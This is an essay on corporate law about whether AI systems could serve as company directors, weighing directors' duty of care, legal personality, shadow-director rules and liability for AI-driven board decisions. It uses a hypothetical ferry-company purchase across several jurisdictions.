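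Bell accepts that directors may increasingly benefit from using AI to check their beliefs, especially when a decision involves large amounts of data. But he thinks requiring boards to search the whole "universe" of digital information is too prescriptive, because they often have to decide quickly. He focuses on whether they have enough reliable information to make an informed decision.

The comparison with hedging is imperfect, because a hedge does a fairly predictable job, whereas Chiu and Lim's main complaint about ML is that its results are not predictable. So before the duty of care could require a particular tool, someone would have to show that it improves this kind of decision. Evidence of general ability would not be enough because, as Menon warned, AI can do brilliantly on one task and fail on an apparently simpler one. Godwin adds that the tool would have to be affordable and quick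 enough to use, and that much would depend on industry standards and the available expertise. The directors would also need to be able to check the output well enough to keep making the decision themselves.

The case would be stronger if directors commonly used AI for decisions like the ferry purchase, but there is little sign yet that they do. Bell cites a March 2025 survey by Britain's Institute of Directors in which 62.5% of business leaders used AI in some capacity at work, about half of them only sometimes. Those uses could include anything from drafting emails to assessing a takeover.

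Even if directors had a duty to use AI, they could reject its recommendation for good reasons. Suppose a cheap and well-tested program searches planning announcements, and most shipping companies use it before buying a business, but the shipping line's directors don't. If they then buy the ferry company without learning about the bridge, they may well have breached the duty of care. To recover its loss under the reasoning in Goh's case, the company would still have to prove that the program would have found the bridge and that the board would then have decided against the purchase.

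## Whether an AI could be a director, and who would answer for it

The shipping line's shareholders might tire of directors who merely check the software's work, and elect the AI system to the board in their place. The election would fail in Singapore, Britain, Delaware and Australia because the law there does not treat an AI system as a person.

### Who may be a director

Section 145 of Singapore's *Companies Act 1967* requires a director to be a natural person (a human being) who is at least 18 and has full legal capacity, which rules out both companies and software. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of America's largest companies, also requires every director to be a natural person. Bell notes that Australia has a similar rule.

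Britain is less strict. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others can be any legal person, including a company, according to an official note to the Act. Parliament has passed a rule that would require every director to be human, subject to exceptions, but it was not yet in force in August 2026. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought into force only the government's power to make the exceptions.

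An AI system does not meet even the looser British test, because it has no legal personality. It cannot owe the company a duty of care, and it has no property from which to pay damages. It also could not take up the post in the usual way. Other provisions of Singapore's *Companies Act 1967* require new directors to declare that they consent to act and are not disqualified, and a declaration produced by software would bind nobody.

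Shareholders who went ahead anyway could become personally liable for the company's debts. If the shipping line were a Singapore company and replaced its whole board with software, it would lack the locally resident director that the Act requires. After six months, any shareholder who knew this would be liable for any debts it took on from then on.

### A company run by AI as a director

British law still lets companies serve as directors, so an AI system could come close to holding a board seat through a company. Suppose the shipping line appoints Helm Ltd, whose only business is to run an AI system and vote as it recommends. Helm is a legal person, so it can hold the office, owe duties and be sued. The shipping line would still need one human director, and so would Helm if it were a British company. Even if Helm's human director only passed on the AI's vote, they would owe Helm the ordinary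 duties of a director.

The government plans to narrow this route. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a plan from the British company registry, describes a future rule under which a company could serve as a director only if all its own directors were human and had verified their identities. Overseas companies could not serve as directors. The plan gives no date for the change. Helm could comply by appointing human directors who always follow the AI, so the rule would ensure that an identifiable person was behind the vote, but not that the person had thought about it.

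Some scholars think companies make better directors than people do. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson have proposed that specialist firms provide a company's whole board as a service. Bainbridge argues in a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) that limiting boards to natural persons prevents a valuable experiment. Such a firm could use AI for much of its work, though the proposal is not about AI. A large firm with money and a reputation to lose would be worth suing, unlike Helm, which has only £100 in the bank.

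### Influence without a seat

The law sometimes imposes directors' duties on a shadow director, someone who has not been appointed as a director but whose instructions the board habitually follows. Bell concludes that in Australia the AI would not be a shadow director even if the shipping line's directors adopted every recommendation it made, because a shadow director has to be a person. A company can be a shadow director because Australian law counts it as a person.

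Bell doubts that this should settle the matter. The rule exists to catch those with real influence over a company, so he asks why an influential AI system should be exempt from the standard. He also asks how anyone could hold it to account. The company that supplied the system might be liable, or the company that used it, or both. Bell wonders whether the answer should depend on who controlled the data and the settings, and notes that claims against foreign suppliers could raise hard questions of jurisdiction. He leaves these questions open because he is a sitting judge who may have to decide such cases.

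A person who acts through the AI would be easier to hold liable. Suppose a shareholder with 60% of the votes sets the system's goals, and the directors always do what it recommends. A court could well find that the directors are following the shareholder's instructions, given through the software. The argument is much weaker against a supplier that sells the same system to 500 companies and gives no instructions about any of them.

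### Whether AI should have legal personality

Legislatures gave companies legal personality and could give it to AI systems too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". Eidenmüller and Wagner discuss the idea in *Law by Algorithm*, the 2021 book that Lim reviewed. Their chapters on liability treat it as a legal rather than a philosophical question. On that approach, a robot does not need a mind to be a legal person, any more than a company does, and the decision depends on what the new status would achieve.

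In a chapter of his own, Eidenmüller makes the more philosophical argument that a legal system built on utilitarian values, where rules are judged by their effect on overall welfare, should treat smart robots like humans. He thinks the case against doing so rests on arguments about what we can know and what kind of thing a robot is.

A central worry in the book is that electronic persons would let others avoid paying for the harm those electronic persons cause. Suppose the AI director buys the ferry company for $300 million, and the purchase proves worthless. If only the AI is liable and it has $1 million, its developer and the people who installed it pay nothing towards the other $299 million. Eidenmüller and Wagner discuss requiring such systems to hold assets or carry insurance. Humans or companies would have to provide the assets or pay the premiums, so they would still bear the cost.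 Eidenmüller and Wagner do not expect robots with legal personality "anytime soon".

In a 2022 post about the book, Wagner points out that the owner of a self-driving car has become a passenger, while the manufacturer "drives" a whole fleet with one algorithm. Because control has moved to the manufacturer, he thinks liability rules should focus more on it. This reasoning applies only partly to boards. The supplier of an off-the-shelf AI director may control it much as a carmaker controls a self-driving car, but a company that chooses the system's goals, data and spending limits keeps much of the control.

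In his 2023 review, Lim considers two arguments for giving AI legal personality and finds that neither necessarily justifies it. One concerns unbundled products, whose parts come from different suppliers. The shipping line's AI director might combine a language model from California, freight data from a London broker, forecasting software from a Singapore start-up and instructions written by the company's own staff. When the ferry purchase fails, each supplier can blame the others. If the AI were a legal person, the shipping line would have a single defendant to sue.

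The other argument is that the shipping line might be unable to prove that a flaw in the system caused its loss, even if one supplier had built everything. Passenger numbers may have fallen because of the new bridge, which the system should have taken into account, or because of a recession that nobody foresaw.

There are good reasons to agree with Lim on both points. A legislature that wants a single defendant can make one of the existing suppliers liable for the whole package and let it recover from the others. Suing the AI would not help prove whether the bridge or the recession emptied the ferries. A court could presume that the system was to blame unless someone proved otherwise, but it could apply the same presumption to the developer. In Britain, a company like Helm can already hold the assets and face the claim, so there is even less need for a new kind of legal person. Lim's conclusion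 does not rule out legal personality, however. It might be useful for a system built from free software if its developers were anonymous and no company stood behind it.

### What a company loses when no human decides

Lim distinguishes between AI-assisted and AI-substitutionary adjudication in the context of disputes. If we extend the distinction to boards, directors who read the AI's forecast before voting on whether to buy the ferry company are AI-assisted, while a system that buys the company without any human considering the purchase is AI-substitutionary. The law's usual means of holding a board to account are weaker in the second case.

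Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that a person was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. This is harder when an ML system makes the decision, because human agency is then, as Chiu and Lim write, "one-step removed". They report Yavar Bathaee's proposal to widen the test of causation, so that people who designed a highly autonomous system or set its limits would count as close enough to the harm. They also report Bryan Casey's view that the existing test can work if the system's decision-making is completely transparent. Chiu and Lim observe that both approaches place the blame on designers or supervisors. Their discussion concerns injured outsiders, but a company trying to recover its own loss would face much the same difficulty.

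AI could make causation easier to prove in one respect. Nobody could show what Goh Jin Hian would have done if he had been better informed, but the shipping line could rerun its AI director a hundred times with the news about the bridge added and count how often it still decided to buy the ferry company. This would work only if the shipping line had kept the same version of the system and a full record of its inputs. The reruns would not show whether anyone had been at fault.

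Chiu and Lim discuss several ways to compensate people harmed by ML. Insurers or a fund set up in advance could pay, or the law could place liability on the company that deploys the system or on the developer. These remedies can replace only some of what a human director provides.

Money is the easiest part to replace, since few human directors could pay $300 million either. Chiu and Lim see the appeal of insurance or a fund for self-driving cars, because it would spare drivers and victims complex litigation. A failed purchase differs from a car accident because boards take risks deliberately, and directors who acted carefully and honestly do not normally pay when a risk goes wrong. A fund that covered every bad purchase by an AI director would insure shareholders against ordinary business losses. To avoid that, the fund would need a test for whether the AI's decision was bad enough to justify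 compensation, which is again a question of fault.

Holding the deployer liable works well for outsiders. If the AI director cuts the maintenance budget and a ferry sinks, the passengers can claim against the shipping line. Deployer liability doesn't help the shipping line recover its own loss on the purchase, because the shipping line deployed the system and would be suing itself.

The developer could pay for that loss, but its contract may exclude liability, and Chiu and Lim note that courts may uphold such clauses between businesses as reasonable. They also have doubts about product liability, the law on harm from defective products, because courts and legislators would have to adapt it to ML and the burden could hold back small, innovative companies. Wagner also questioned in 2022 whether the European Union's rules covered software and what would count as a defect in an algorithm. The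 EU has since adopted rules that expressly cover software, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, not companies for poor investments.

In Singapore, a court can ban a director of an insolvent company from company boards for up to five years if the director's conduct shows unfitness. A director who breaks the ban can be fined up to S$10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. A regulator could also ban a faulty AI director, and could remove it from 500 boards in a day. It would be harder to stop the supplier from changing the AI slightly and selling it under another name.

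A threat of prison does not deter software, so the law would have to deter the people behind it. Liability for developers gives them a reason to test the system before selling it, and liability for deployers gives shareholders a reason to choose it carefully. Insurance can weaken both incentives unless insurers charge more for systems with poor records. Neither form of liability carries the personal disgrace of a ban, which may worry a director more than a claim that an insurer will pay.

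A lawyer can ask a human director in court why the ferry company seemed worth $300 million, then compare the answer with the director's emails. An AI system can also give an explanation, often a more fluent one, but it may not describe how the system reached the decision. Compensation does not reveal the actual reasons, and a fund that pays regardless of fault could make them harder to learn, because nobody would need to find out what went wrong. A court or an insurer could at least insist that companies keep the system's instructions, inputs and outputs. Chiu and Lim raise the related objection that it may be too soon to give up on fault, since courts may yet work out what responsible use of ML requires.

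A court assessing good faith has no settled way to decide whether an AI system honestly believed anything, but it can examine the people who gave the system its goals. If the 60% shareholder secretly owned half of the ferry company and set the AI to favour that company, the shareholder would have acted dishonestly, and a court might hold the shareholder responsible as a shadow director.

But an AI system could favour the seller without anyone intending it or acting dishonestly, perhaps because its training data came largely from banks that earn fees when deals go through. An insurer, deployer or developer might pay for the loss, but only as it would for any other error. Company law treats a director who betrays the company more harshly than one who makes a mistake, and compensation schemes have no obvious way to preserve that difference.

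### The case for AI directors

The best argument for AI directors is that human directors often fail at the job they are there to do. Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, starts from the problem that managers may run a company for their own benefit. Shareholders cannot watch managers closely, so independent directors are supposed to. Yet most large companies had independent directors before the 2008 financial crisis, and Enron and WorldCom had them when they collapsed years earlier. Kamalnath reports the argument that the rules focused on financial independence and neglected independence of mind. Directors who have served together for years can become friends and hesitate to challenge one another.

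An AI director would have no career, shares or friendships in the company that could bias its judgment. It could also read all the board papers. In *ASIC v Healey*, an Australian case, directors complained that crucial information had been lost in a very large set of them. Kamalnath expects AI to assist directors first, and does not propose replacing them immediately. She thinks that as the technology becomes more reliable, the law will have to require a company's officers to make sure it is used safely and efficiently.

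Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that American companies should already be free to appoint AI directors, though none would have to. Daeenabi thinks the requirement for human directors has largely historical roots and fits poorly with the freedom of contract that American business otherwise enjoys. Martin Petrin goes further and predicts that a single program will take over the work of the board and eventually that of the managers. Bell places this prediction at the extreme end of the debate.

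Freedom from self-interest is an advantage, and the shipping line's shareholders might reasonably prefer an AI director to a chairman who golfs with the chief executive. But Enriques and Zetzsche's worry about who selects the software applies here too, since the AI would pursue the goals that someone gave it. An AI director with no personal stake would also lose nothing if it approved a careless deal, so it would lack one reason that human directors have to take care.

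Daeenabi's appeal to choice is convincing for shareholders who have agreed to an AI director. It is less convincing for the bank that lent to the shipping line before the AI was appointed, and for the line's ferry passengers, who cannot vote on its directors. A law allowing AI directors would need to protect the bank and the passengers, for instance by requiring insurance for their claims.

Allowing an AI director alongside humans would preserve much more accountability than an all-AI board. Suppose the shipping line has nine directors, and the AI breaks a four-to-four tie in favour of the ferry purchase. The four humans who voted with it still owe their duties, must still explain themselves, and can still face disqualification. But they might gain a new defence, because Singapore's statutory protection for directors covers reliance on fellow directors. If the law made an AI system a director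 and the board put it in charge of valuing acquisitions, the four could argue that they were entitled to trust its figures. A legislature that allowed AI directors would have to decide whether to permit this defence.
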